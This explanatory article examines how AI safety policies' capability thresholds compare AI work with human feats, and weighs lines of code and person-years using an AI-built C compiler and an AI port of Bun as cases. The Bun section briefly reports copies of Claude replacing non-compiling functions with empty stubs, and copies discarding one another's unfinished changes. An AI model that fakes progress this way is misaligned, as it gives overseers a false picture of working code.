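# Judging whether two engineering feats are equally hard for AI capability thresholds

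## What safety policies equate, and what "equally hard" can mean

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that, once reached, calls for stronger safeguards under a company's safety policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, includes one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. It applies once the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive price, which Anthropic defines as a cost within a factor of 5. This wording is from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on a page last updated on December 2. OpenAI and Google have also published thresholds, and many of them compare an AI system with some human achievement.

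People who apply such a threshold rarely see an AI system replace a research department. More often, they have to decide whether a finished piece of work, such as a web browser written by an AI system, is as hard as the work specified in the threshold. An engineering feat is a completed piece of engineering work, described together with the conditions under which the builder did it. The reference feat is the known achievement to which another feat is compared. An equivalence claim is a statement that two feats are equally hard in a named respect, for a named kind of worker, within a stated tolerance.

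Several measures could support a claim that two engineering feats are equally hard, including lines of code, person-years of labour and the hours skilled people need for the same job. Whether any of them is good enough depends on what the safety policies equate and what "equally hard" means.

### What a threshold triggers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals a meaningful rise in risk if existing safeguards stay as they are, and a corresponding need to upgrade them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

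Anthropic loosened that tie in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Its reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

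Meeting the research threshold still has consequences under version 3.4. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of all critical AI-development work (which AI systems would search for threats), systematic assessments of how Claude behaves, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. A model that meets the threshold also counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant.

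The other two companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 15, 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model at High requires security controls that meet a set standard. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) pairs each level of machine-learning research ability with a recommended level of security against theft of the model, using a scale based on one by the research organisation RAND. For the highest research level, Google recommends security level 4 and accepts that this may have "substantial innovation costs". A false alarm can therefore stop or slow a company's work, while a missed crossing leaves a dangerous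 system behind safeguards that its developer designed for a weaker one.

Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, and states in it that the Preparedness Framework remains in use.

### Tasks, workers and pace

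Each threshold for AI research equates an AI system's work with a set of tasks, a worker, or a pace of progress.

Anthropic's version 2.2 contains the clearest task standard. A model reached Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint if it could perform, on its own, a wide range of advanced software engineering tasks "that would take a domain expert human 2-8 hours to complete". The checkpoint was set below the research thresholds. If a model fell short of it, Anthropic considered that sufficient proof that the model was below those thresholds too. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would begin testing for the research thresholds.

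Of the three kinds, a task standard is the easiest to test. An evaluator collects tasks, times experts on them and then runs the model. Measurements of an AI system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, grew from the same idea. But different sets of tasks can fit the wording of the same standard. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it replaced the placeholder tasks in its first policy with others that it thought tested the 2-to-8-hour standard better, although the policy was ambiguous and may have required a formal amendment for the change. The standard also covers a wide range, since an eight-hour task takes four times as long as a two-hour one.

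Worker standards are defined by comparison with a person or a team. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic set its AI R&D-4 threshold at the point where a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" on its staff. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that confidently ruling out this level required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current version uses the entire research staff as the comparison instead of an entry-level researcher.

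OpenAI's High level sounds similar but equates two effects on an organisation. The model's impact must be equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. A model could reach High without being able to do an assistant's job if it helped the researchers as much as an assistant would, perhaps by doing a few parts of the job extremely fast.

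Google's version of the worker standard is its "ML R&D automation level 1". A model reaches this level if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at an "approximately comparable" total cost. "Any" most naturally means every such team, but it could also mean at least one, which would be a much weaker requirement. "Approximately comparable" is also looser than Anthropic's factor of 5 because it gives no number.

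Pace standards compare one period of AI progress with another, without reference to a human worker. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set its AI R&D-5 threshold at the point where the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective compute counts both the computation used in training and the improvements that make each unit of it more productive. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for more computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for enhancements after the main training run. The threshold is therefore 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold growth in one year, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

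Version 3.0 replaced the calculation with a threshold that a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems' overall abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that it meant the rate of improvement in abilities. It rewrote the threshold to say so in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on the grounds that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress".

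The two meanings can differ widely. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 thinking and programming and 50 waiting for training runs to finish. If AI tools make the people twice as fast, their work takes 25 days and the whole project takes 75. Doubling their productivity has sped up progress by a third.

The current text, version 3.4, is stricter still. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double each of two baseline rates: the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

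The changes address the case where overall progress holds steady or slows but is still much faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's contribution. It wants to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic judged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

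OpenAI's Critical level combines two kinds of standard. A model reaches it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which is a worker standard, or by producing a generational improvement in models in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's examples are the step from its model o1 to its model o3 for a generation, and four weeks for the shortened time. A fivefold speed-up is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, although the baselines differ. OpenAI compares with actual progress in 2024, while Anthropic compares partly with a world without AI researchers, which nobody can observe.

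Google's pace standard, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", sets no numerical threshold. A model reaches this level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The words "has been used" make this a test of what has already happened, whereas Anthropic also accepts a forecast.

Each kind of standard relies on an equivalence claim, but in a different place. With a task standard the claim is explicit, since the evaluator has to say that what the model did is as hard as a task that takes an expert a certain number of hours. A worker standard requires many comparisons, because a job consists of many tasks, some of which nobody has written down, and a single impressive feat covers only a few of them. With a pace standard the comparison is less obvious because it is in the unit of progress. To find that a generation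 of models arrived in a fifth of the time, OpenAI has to decide that the new step was as big as the step from o1 to o3.

### Size, effort, complexity and difficulty

People who call one project "bigger" or "harder" than another may mean any of four properties. Size is how much somebody built, in lines of code or in functions delivered. Effort is the human labour the project took, in person-months or person-years. Complexity is how much the project's parts depend on one another, so that nobody can understand or change one part without thinking about others. Difficulty is how unlikely a given worker, human or AI, is to succeed under given conditions.

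Two invented programs show how the four differ. One is an office system with 400 data-entry forms, all variations on the same pattern. The other is a lock-free queue, a short piece of code that lets several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) pass items to one another without making each other wait.

| | 400 data-entry forms | Lock-free queue |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 60,000 lines | 300 lines |
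| Effort | 24 person-months | 1 person-month |
| Complexity | Low: each form works alone | High: every step of one thread can upset the others |
| Difficulty for a competent programmer | 95 in 100 succeed | 20 in 100 succeed |

The forms are 200 times as large as the queue and take 24 times as much effort, but the queue is the one most programmers would get wrong, because its code has to be right for every order in which threads can interleave their steps. Three threads that take ten steps each can interleave them in about 5.6 trillion orders, and a test run samples only a few.

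Difficulty can change while complexity stays the same, even though the two look like the same thing in this table. If the programmer gets a model checker, a tool that automatically works through the possible orders and reports any that fail, the queue is as complex as before, with the same parts and interactions. But it is much less difficult, because the programmer now learns of each mistake within minutes.

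Records of effort can also make a feat that most people fail at look easy, because they mostly describe projects that somebody completed. The figure of one person-month for the queue comes from the programmers who succeeded. It leaves out the work of the other 80 in 100, some of whom may have worked for longer.

### Hard for whom, with what tools, to what standard

Difficulty as defined here is a probability, and a probability of success has no value until the conditions are fixed. One can write it as

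P(success | worker, tools, standard)

where the bar means "given". Two feats are equally hard for a worker if this number is about the same for both, with the tools and the standard held constant. Change any of the three and the claim may fail.

Whether two feats are equally hard depends most obviously on the worker. Suppose a specialist in concurrent code succeeds with the queue 95 times in 100. The queue and the forms are then equally hard for that specialist, but far from equally hard for the ordinary programmer in the table. The policies partly address this by naming a type of worker, such as a domain expert, an entry-level researcher or a mid-career engineer. But the point of a threshold is to learn something about an AI system, and two feats that are equally hard for a human expert may not be equally hard for the AI. OpenAI comes close to admitting this. At the middle of its three tiers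 for loss of control, a model's impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks", but the model may have "relative strengths and weaknesses". One of the examples for that tier is that the model reliably completes complex software projects from end to end. If its strengths happen to lie in the type of project that evaluators choose, the model will seem closer to the human expert than it is.

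A threshold that compares a model with people using other tools should specify the date of those tools as well as describe them. The thresholds for biological weapons do this more carefully than those for AI research. OpenAI measures the help that a model gives a novice against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in version 2.2, compared attackers who had full access to the model with attackers who had the online resources of 2023, and assumed that both had funding and up to a year but no specialised expertise at the start. It noted in a footnote that the comparison "is hard to make in practice". OpenAI's High level for self-improvement also refers to researchers as they were in 2024. Anthropic's current worker standard has no such date. Its research staff use Claude, so "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" could mean those people with or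 without their present tools. The team with its tools is harder to replace, and becomes harder to replace each time the tools improve.

A test oracle is anything a builder can use to check automatically whether an output is correct, such as an existing program to compare it with. It can make a "hard" feat "routine" without any change in the builder's skill, because the builder can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If a single attempt at the queue has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of producing at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, because a builder who has misunderstood the problem once tends to misunderstand it again, so the gain is usually smaller.

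The standard of success can reverse a ranking. Suppose a worker gets each of the 400 forms exactly right 99 times in 100, never checks anything, and makes mistakes independently from one form to the next. If a few faulty forms are acceptable, the job is easy. If all 400 must be perfect, the chance of success is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or less than 2 in 100, and the dull program is harder for this worker than the queue is for the ordinary programmer. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per form, the chance rises to 67 in 100. The difficulty of meeting a policy's threshold therefore depends heavily on words such as "fully" and "reliably", but none of the thresholds quoted here attaches a success rate to them.

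The standard also includes cost. Anthropic's factor of 5 and Google's requirement of comparable costs exclude a system that can do a research team's work only at a hundred times the price. That makes sense for a threshold about acceleration, because a company would be unlikely to replace its staff at that price. Evidence about a feat is therefore incomplete unless it includes what the feat cost.

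Evaluators learn very little from ties at the extremes. If an AI system fails at two feats every time, they are equally hard for it by definition, even if one is just out of reach and the other is decades away. The same is true of two feats at which it always succeeds. The probability of success separates one feat from another only in the range between these extremes.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

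A tolerance such as "within a factor of 5" makes sense only on a scale where factors have a meaning.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. OpenAI's High and Critical levels form one, and so do job grades. A mid-career engineer ranks above an entry-level engineer, but the ranking doesn't measure how far above, so a company could renumber its grades from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 11 without losing information. An ordinal scale can give two feats the same rank, but it can't express that their difficulties are within a factor of two of each other.

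An interval scale also fixes the size of differences, but its zero is set by convention. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The two-to-one ratio disappears in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" stays true whatever the unit. Lines of code, person-months, hours and dollars are all ratio scales, and Anthropic's factor of 5 applies to cost in dollars.

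Size and effort can therefore be compared by factors. Difficulty is harder to compare this way, even though a probability has a true zero, because the factor depends on whether one compares success rates or failure rates. Suppose a worker succeeds at one feat 95 times in 100 and at another 80 times. The success rates differ by a factor of about 1.2, well within a tolerance of two, but the failure rates, 5 and 20 in 100, differ by a factor of four. Anyone who sets a tolerance for difficulty therefore has to say which rate it limits, and for safety-critical software the failure rate is probably the better choice. Complexity is harder still to compare because it has no agreed unit, and often people can defend only a ranking.

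Pace standards also depend on the scale, though less visibly. A rate of progress is a difference in ability divided by time, so "double the rate" needs a scale on which differences are comparable (at least an interval scale), and the result depends on which scale is chosen. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows 9-fold in a baseline year, from a 3-fold increase in computation and a 3-fold gain in efficiency. Anthropic counts progress in multiplications, so double the rate means fitting two baseline years of growth into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In plain units, the baseline year adds 8 to a starting value of 1, so double the rate adds 16 and brings the total to 17. Researchers in the field normally think in multiplications, with good reason, but the phrase "double the rate of progress" is ambiguous without the footnote.

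### Why near-equality does not carry over

Suppose evaluators count two feats as equal in effort if one took no more than twice the effort of the other. Feat A took 10 person-years, feat B took 20 and feat C took 40. A and B count as equal, and so do B and C, but A and C do not, because C took four times the effort of A.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Unlike exact equality, equality within a tolerance is not transitive. If each comparison allows a difference of up to a factor of t, the first and last items in a chain of k comparisons can differ by a factor of tᵏ. With Anthropic's factor of 5, they can differ by a factor of 25 after two comparisons and 125 after three. A tighter tolerance slows this growth but doesn't stop it. For example, eight successive increases of 10 per cent more than double the starting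 value.

Evaluators can easily build chains like this without noticing. One might match a new AI-built program with a program that an earlier AI system wrote. Someone else had already matched that earlier program with a human project, which was itself a stand-in for the work of the researcher named in the policy. Even if each of the three judgements is accurate to within a factor of two, the resulting comparison between the new program and the researcher's work could be off by a factor of eight.

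Comparing every new feat directly with one fixed reference feat prevents the build-up, although two feats that both pass can still differ by a factor of four if one is at the top of the permitted range and the other at the bottom. Fixed bands restore transitivity, because two feats in the same band as a third are in the same band as each other. But they can separate feats that are close in size and group feats that are further apart. With bands of 10 to 20 and 20 to 40 person-years, projects of 19 and 21 person-years fall into different bands, while projects of 21 and 39 share one.

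A threshold doesn't require equal difficulty, only that what the AI did is at least as hard as the reference feat. "At least as hard as" is transitive if applied exactly, but with slack the standard can also drift, and only downward. If each evaluator accepts "at least as hard, give or take a factor of two", each comparison in a chain can halve the required effort, so after three comparisons a feat can pass with an eighth of the effort that the reference feat took.

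## Lines of code as a measure of a feat

Lines of code are the easiest measure to obtain, because anyone with the source can count them in seconds. Two feats from 2026 help test how far such a count can support a claim that two feats are equally hard. One is a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which 16 Claude agents wrote for about $20,000. The other is an 11-day port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig.

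### The C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking AI agents to write an optimising compiler in Rust, using only Rust's standard library. It had to behave like GCC, an established compiler, and be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He specified a few features of the design, such as the form code should take between reading and output, but not how to build them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access.

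Each agent worked in a loop on its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work and merged its changes with the other agents' changes. No agent managed the others. They ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks.

Carlini left all of the programming to Claude and put most of his effort into tests and feedback. He found compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features as they added new ones, he set up automatic checks to prevent this. He also gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code.

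The test suites were the main test oracle until the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling the kernel is one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then added GCC as a second oracle. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could narrow down which files caused the failure, and each agent could work on a different bug. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* saw this as a large human contribution, because an engineer had to redesign the tests whenever the agents got stuck.

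The compiler could build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families, although it relied on GCC for a small piece of start-up code on one of them. The project's public repository, Anthropic's *CCC* (short for "Claude's C Compiler"), lists over 150 other programs that the compiler has built.

### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager and a test runner. Many of its crashes and memory leaks came from code that released memory too early, twice or never. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he wanted to move Bun from Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

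Claude started with a complete, working program of 1,448 Zig files, and the Rust version was to keep that program's architecture. The port did not change the C and C++ libraries that Bun relies on, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser.

Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. A second document listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust programmers often have to state and Zig programmers do not. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows with up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others reviewed it on the assumption that it was wrong. Sumner monitored the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of the code.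 At one point, when functions would not compile, copies of Claude were replacing them with empty stubs. This stopped a few hours after he edited a prompt.

There were two ways to check the port. Reviewers could compare each new file with the Zig original, and Bun's test suite ran unchanged on either version because it was written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. On Linux the suite made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code once every test passed on all six platforms. Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the same test suite had missed the bugs Sumner complained of in the Zig version.

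The port cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, argues that both this figure and the 11 days understate the feat because they exclude the automated testing and the work that Claude and Anthropic's staff did after the merge on May 14. His guess of nearly $800,000 by late July assumes spending of $10,000 a day, for which he has no direct evidence. But Sumner himself points out that the merge was not a release. Bun (2026) announced the first official version in Rust on August 20, along with many new features. Carlini and Sumner both work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so both accounts come from the company whose model did the work.

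### Physical and logical lines

A physical line is a line of text in a source file. Most counts leave out blank lines and comments. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of security flaws in cryptographic software, also excluded header files, which in C mainly hold declarations that other files share. A logical line is one complete statement or declaration, however much text it takes up.

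This C function returns the largest of *n* numbers:

```c
/* Return the largest of n numbers. */
int largest(int *a, int n)
{
    int best = a[0];

    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > best)
            best = a[i];

    return best;
}
```

It has 11 lines of text, or 8 without the comment and the two blank lines. It has 6 logical lines: the function itself, the declaration of `best`, the loop, the test, the assignment and the return. (A rule that ignores the function's heading gives 5.) A programmer who likes compact code could write the same function like this:

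```c
int largest(int *a, int n) { int best = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) if (a[i] > best) best = a[i];
    return best; }
```

The physical count has now dropped from 11 lines to 3, but there are still 6 logical lines and the processor does the same work. Logical lines are therefore better for comparing programmers with different habits, though a counting tool needs separate rules for each language to find them.

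The counts for the two feats vary in a similar way. Sumner gives three figures for Bun:

| What Sumner counted | Lines | Multiple of the compiler's 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zig code before the port, without comments | 535,496 | 5.4 |
| Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 7.8 |
| Lines that the port added | 1,009,272 | 10.1 |

The compiler's size is uncertain too. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) gives 106,000 lines in 351 files, but also an average of 531 lines per file, which implies about 186,000 lines. The average may include comments and blank lines that the total leaves out. With the larger figure, Bun's Zig code is only 2.9 times as long as the compiler, so "five times the lines" could be anything from three to ten.

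### What makes a count larger

The same task can take more lines in one programming language than in another. In Python, `max(a)` replaces the whole function above. This is why estimators use a different rate for each language when they convert lines into function points, a unit that measures what a program does for its users. The difference between Zig and Rust may be small. Sumner prints an extract from one function in both languages, and it has 15 lines in Zig and 14 in Rust, excluding comments and blank lines. The growth from 535,000 lines to 780,000 probably has other causes, such as comments in the second count and two months of further work.

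Using libraries also lowers the line count, as in the Python example, where somebody else wrote `max`. CCC uses only Rust's standard library, so its count covers almost everything it does. Bun's count leaves out the JavaScript engine, the encryption and the database, all of which come from libraries.

People who count lines in human projects usually exclude generated code, meaning code that a tool produced from a shorter description, because nobody laboured over it. Applying that rule literally to an AI-built program would give a count of zero. Without the rule, the count includes everything the model wrote, and a model can write code very quickly (Sumner's workflows peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute).

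AI systems also tend to write more code than a task needs. Carlini observed that language models often reimplement existing functions, so he had one agent look for duplicates. Shape of Code found long chains of function calls in CCC that end in a function that merely assigns a value. CCC also has features that a compiler of its size hardly needs, and its code for common subexpression elimination (computing a repeated expression only once) had no effect in a few tests. All of this code adds to the line count, so an AI system's 100,000 lines probably accomplish less than 100,000 lines by a careful human programmer. A careless count would also include the 32 documentation files in CCC's source folders, which average 560 lines each and would add another 18,000.

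### "Five times the lines, so at least as hard"

An evaluator might argue that porting Bun was at least as hard as writing the compiler, because Bun has five times as many lines and every line takes some work to get right. Both premises hold up reasonably well. The port took 690 million output tokens (the units of text that a model writes) and the compiler took 140 million, a ratio of 4.9, which is close to the 5.4 for lines. Size tracked the amount of work here, although different models did the two jobs and a single pair of projects could match by chance.

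The last step doesn't follow. A project can take a lot of effort and still be easy, like the office system with 400 data-entry forms.

The port's timing shows that writing the lines had little to do with its difficulty. According to Sumner's hourly chart, commits on May 4, the first full day, added about 796,000 lines. By line count, most of the port was finished that day, but none of the code worked yet. Most of the remaining time went into making it work, as Claude had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then hundreds of failing test files.

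Translation also starts from a finished design. A copy of Claude porting a file could see from the Zig version which functions the file needed, how they stored their data and what they did in unusual cases. Sumner and his colleagues had made those decisions, and corrected many of them, in the five years since he wrote his first line of Zig. The compiler's agents had to make such decisions themselves, including how to divide up the compiler and how to express each C construct on each type of processor. They might discover a bad early decision only when the kernel failed to start.

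A file-by-file translation is also easier to divide among many workers, whereas the compiler's agents had trouble working in parallel on the kernel until Carlini changed the test. But translation has its own difficulties, such as code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the expression from release builds. One such expression in Bun also updated data, so the updates stopped in the Rust release build.

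The difference between translating code and writing it from scratch is less clear for an AI system than for a person. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) points out that Claude's training data included the code of GCC and LLVM, the two main open-source compiler projects. He thinks Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Lattner created LLVM, so he is well placed to recognise its design. Shape of Code also suspected copying, but searches for a selection of CCC's comments found no matches elsewhere. Lattner could still be right if Claude had learnt the designs without memorising the text. In that case, the agents that wrote CCC also had a finished design to work from, but they had to recall it and had no original files to check against.

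The two projects also used different models. Sumner mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a later model than Carlini's Opus 4.6. Carlini tried hard to remove some of CCC's remaining limitations but mostly failed because fixes kept breaking other features, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Sumner's port passed every required test. These outcomes suggest that CCC, the smaller project, was harder for Opus 4.6 than the port was for Fable 5, but settling which project is harder would require giving both to the same model several times.

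### Small compilers and a small kernel

Lines of code are an imperfect measure of difficulty. A compiler with a tenth of CCC's code can do much less than CCC in some respects, but even the smallest C compilers can do a surprising amount.

In October 2004, Fabrice Bellard announced that his C compiler, TinyCC, could compile most of the Linux kernel well enough to start it. *TCCBOOT* (Bellard, 2004) gives the compiler's size as 110 KB, which roughly limits how long its source code could be. If TinyCC had 100,000 lines of source code, each would produce about one byte of machine code on average, and most single instructions on a PC take more than that. Its source must therefore be far shorter than CCC's.

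Bellard did have to patch the kernel because TinyCC lacked several features that the kernel used, including some commands for embedded assembly code and some ways of packing data into memory. He also expected many bugs in the resulting kernel. His kernel was version 2.4.26, two decades older than the one Carlini chose.

Another small compiler, chibicc, has roughly 10,000 lines of C. *chibicc* (rui314, 2020) lists Git, SQLite and libpng among the programs it compiles without changes, and the compiled programs pass their own tests. slimcc, which another programmer developed from chibicc, also builds Python, PHP and PostgreSQL. CCC's list also includes SQLite and PostgreSQL.

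CCC's extra lines let it produce code for four types of processor, while slimcc mainly supports one. They also provide 15 optimisation passes, an assembler and linker, and support for enough of GCC's special features to handle a modern kernel. An independent test in harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) confirmed that CCC could compile all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9, although linking them into a kernel failed. How much the extra code matters depends on what counts as success. An evaluator who asks only for a compiler that can build SQLite could accept chibicc, which has a tenth of CCC's lines, but one who asks for a compiler that can build an unmodified Linux 6.9 would have to rule out the 2004 version of TinyCC.

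The standard matters even more for seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating-system core) with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) estimates that designing and writing it took about 2.2 person-years. The team then proved, with a computer checking each step, that the C code does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into tools and libraries that others could reuse.

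Bun has 58 times as many lines as seL4. Yet Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, a fraction of what the seL4 proof took. seL4 is small only if one counts its code and leaves out the proof, which runs to about 200,000 lines. An evaluator therefore has to know what made the feat hard before choosing which lines to count.

### What studies find in favour of line counts

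Line counts have nevertheless done well in studies that compare them with more elaborate measures. The best known of these measures is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For a simple function, it equals the number of decisions plus one. The function `largest` has two decisions, the loop and the test, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3.

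*Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports that, in one long-established software library, the number of executable lines was about 3.96 times the cyclomatic complexity, or about one decision for every four lines. The fit had an adjusted R² of 0.925, where 1 is perfect, and the study concludes that the two measures are "almost interchangeable". However, the study forced the fitted line through zero, which usually gives a higher R² than ordinary regression.

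Other results agree, with some exceptions. *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014) found a strong correlation between lines of code and cyclomatic complexity in a small data set, but only a weak one between lines and Halstead complexity, which counts a program's operators and operands. Complexity measures also correlate with one another. *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class* (2024) found a correlation of 0.79 across 862,517 Java classes between cyclomatic complexity and the number of methods a class may call when it receives a request. But Landman and colleagues (2016) found only a moderate correlation between lines and cyclomatic complexity in individual Java methods and C functions. They argued that adding up the figures over larger units inflates the correlation.

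Line counts can also help predict security problems. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* cites earlier work in which lines of code and cyclomatic complexity were among the best complexity measures for predicting vulnerabilities in ordinary software. But the 2019 library study found no support for the usual link between such measures and defects, perhaps because users had already found most of the bugs in such mature code.

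Given these studies, evaluators have good reason not to replace line counts with cyclomatic complexity, which would often produce much the same ranking. But the studies don't show that either one measures difficulty. Both are properties of the finished text, so a function has the same number of lines and decisions whether somebody invented it or translated it. Cyclomatic complexity also doesn't capture how much a project's parts depend on one another. The lock-free queue, for instance, might well get a low score.

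Line counts allow a fair comparison when most other things are equal. Kelley makes such a comparison in passing when he sets the Zig compiler's compilation time of 16 seconds against whatever Bun's is now. The Zig compiler has about 600,000 lines, roughly as many as Bun had before the port. Line count is a sensible basis for this comparison because compilation time depends heavily on the amount of code.

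Line counts would be most useful for comparing two feats if both were translations between the same pair of languages, by the same model, with equally thorough tests. An evaluator should then count lines in the original programs instead of the translations, so that verbose code doesn't make a feat look larger, and apply the same counting rule to both. Sumner's highest and lowest figures for Bun differ by a factor of 1.9, and Shape of Code's two figures for the compiler differ by about 1.8. Without a common rule, the ratio between two such counts could be off by a factor of more than three, so even a threefold difference may mean little.

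## Person-years and the COCOMO models

A figure in person-years includes time spent on design, testing and mistakes as well as typing, so it seems more informative than a line count. For a finished human project, the figure comes from time records, but no such records exist for a program that AI agents wrote, so an evaluator has to estimate how long people would have needed. Evaluators usually apply a formula or ask an experienced engineer. For the port of Bun, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 80.

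### People and months

A person-month is the work that one person does in a month. The best-known formulas for estimating how many person-months a software project takes are the COCOMO (Constructive Cost Model) family, which the software engineer Barry Boehm first published in 1981. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000) sets a person-month at 152 working hours, excluding holidays and sick leave, and a person-year at 12 person-months, or 1,824 hours. The hours include design, programming, testing, documentation and project management, but not work by secretaries or senior managers.

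Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a job without having to talk to one another, as they can when picking cotton. Software can rarely be split this way, so a project that takes two people a year probably can't be done by 24 people in a month, even though both come to 24 person-months. Some steps have to wait for others, and newcomers need training from people who already know the project. A group of *n* people also contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may have to coordinate, which is 3 pairs for 3 people but 153 for 18. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

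In COCOMO II, shortening a project's schedule increases the total effort. For an average project of 100,000 lines, the model estimates a normal schedule of 26 months with about 18 people. Finishing in 75 per cent of that time multiplies the effort by 1.43, so the project needs about 34 people for 19 months. The manual has no rating for shorter schedules. Carlini's agents wrote their compiler in two weeks, about 2 per cent of the normal schedule.

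AI agents have coordination problems too, though of a different kind. About two minutes after Sumner set copies of Claude to work on all of Bun's files, they began running commands that shelved or discarded one another's unfinished changes. He banned those commands and split the copies among four working folders. But a new copy of Claude can start work after reading the porting guide, without weeks of training, so Brooks's argument probably applies less strongly to agents that work from good written instructions.

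### The COCOMO II formula

COCOMO II estimates effort from a program's size and two sets of ratings:

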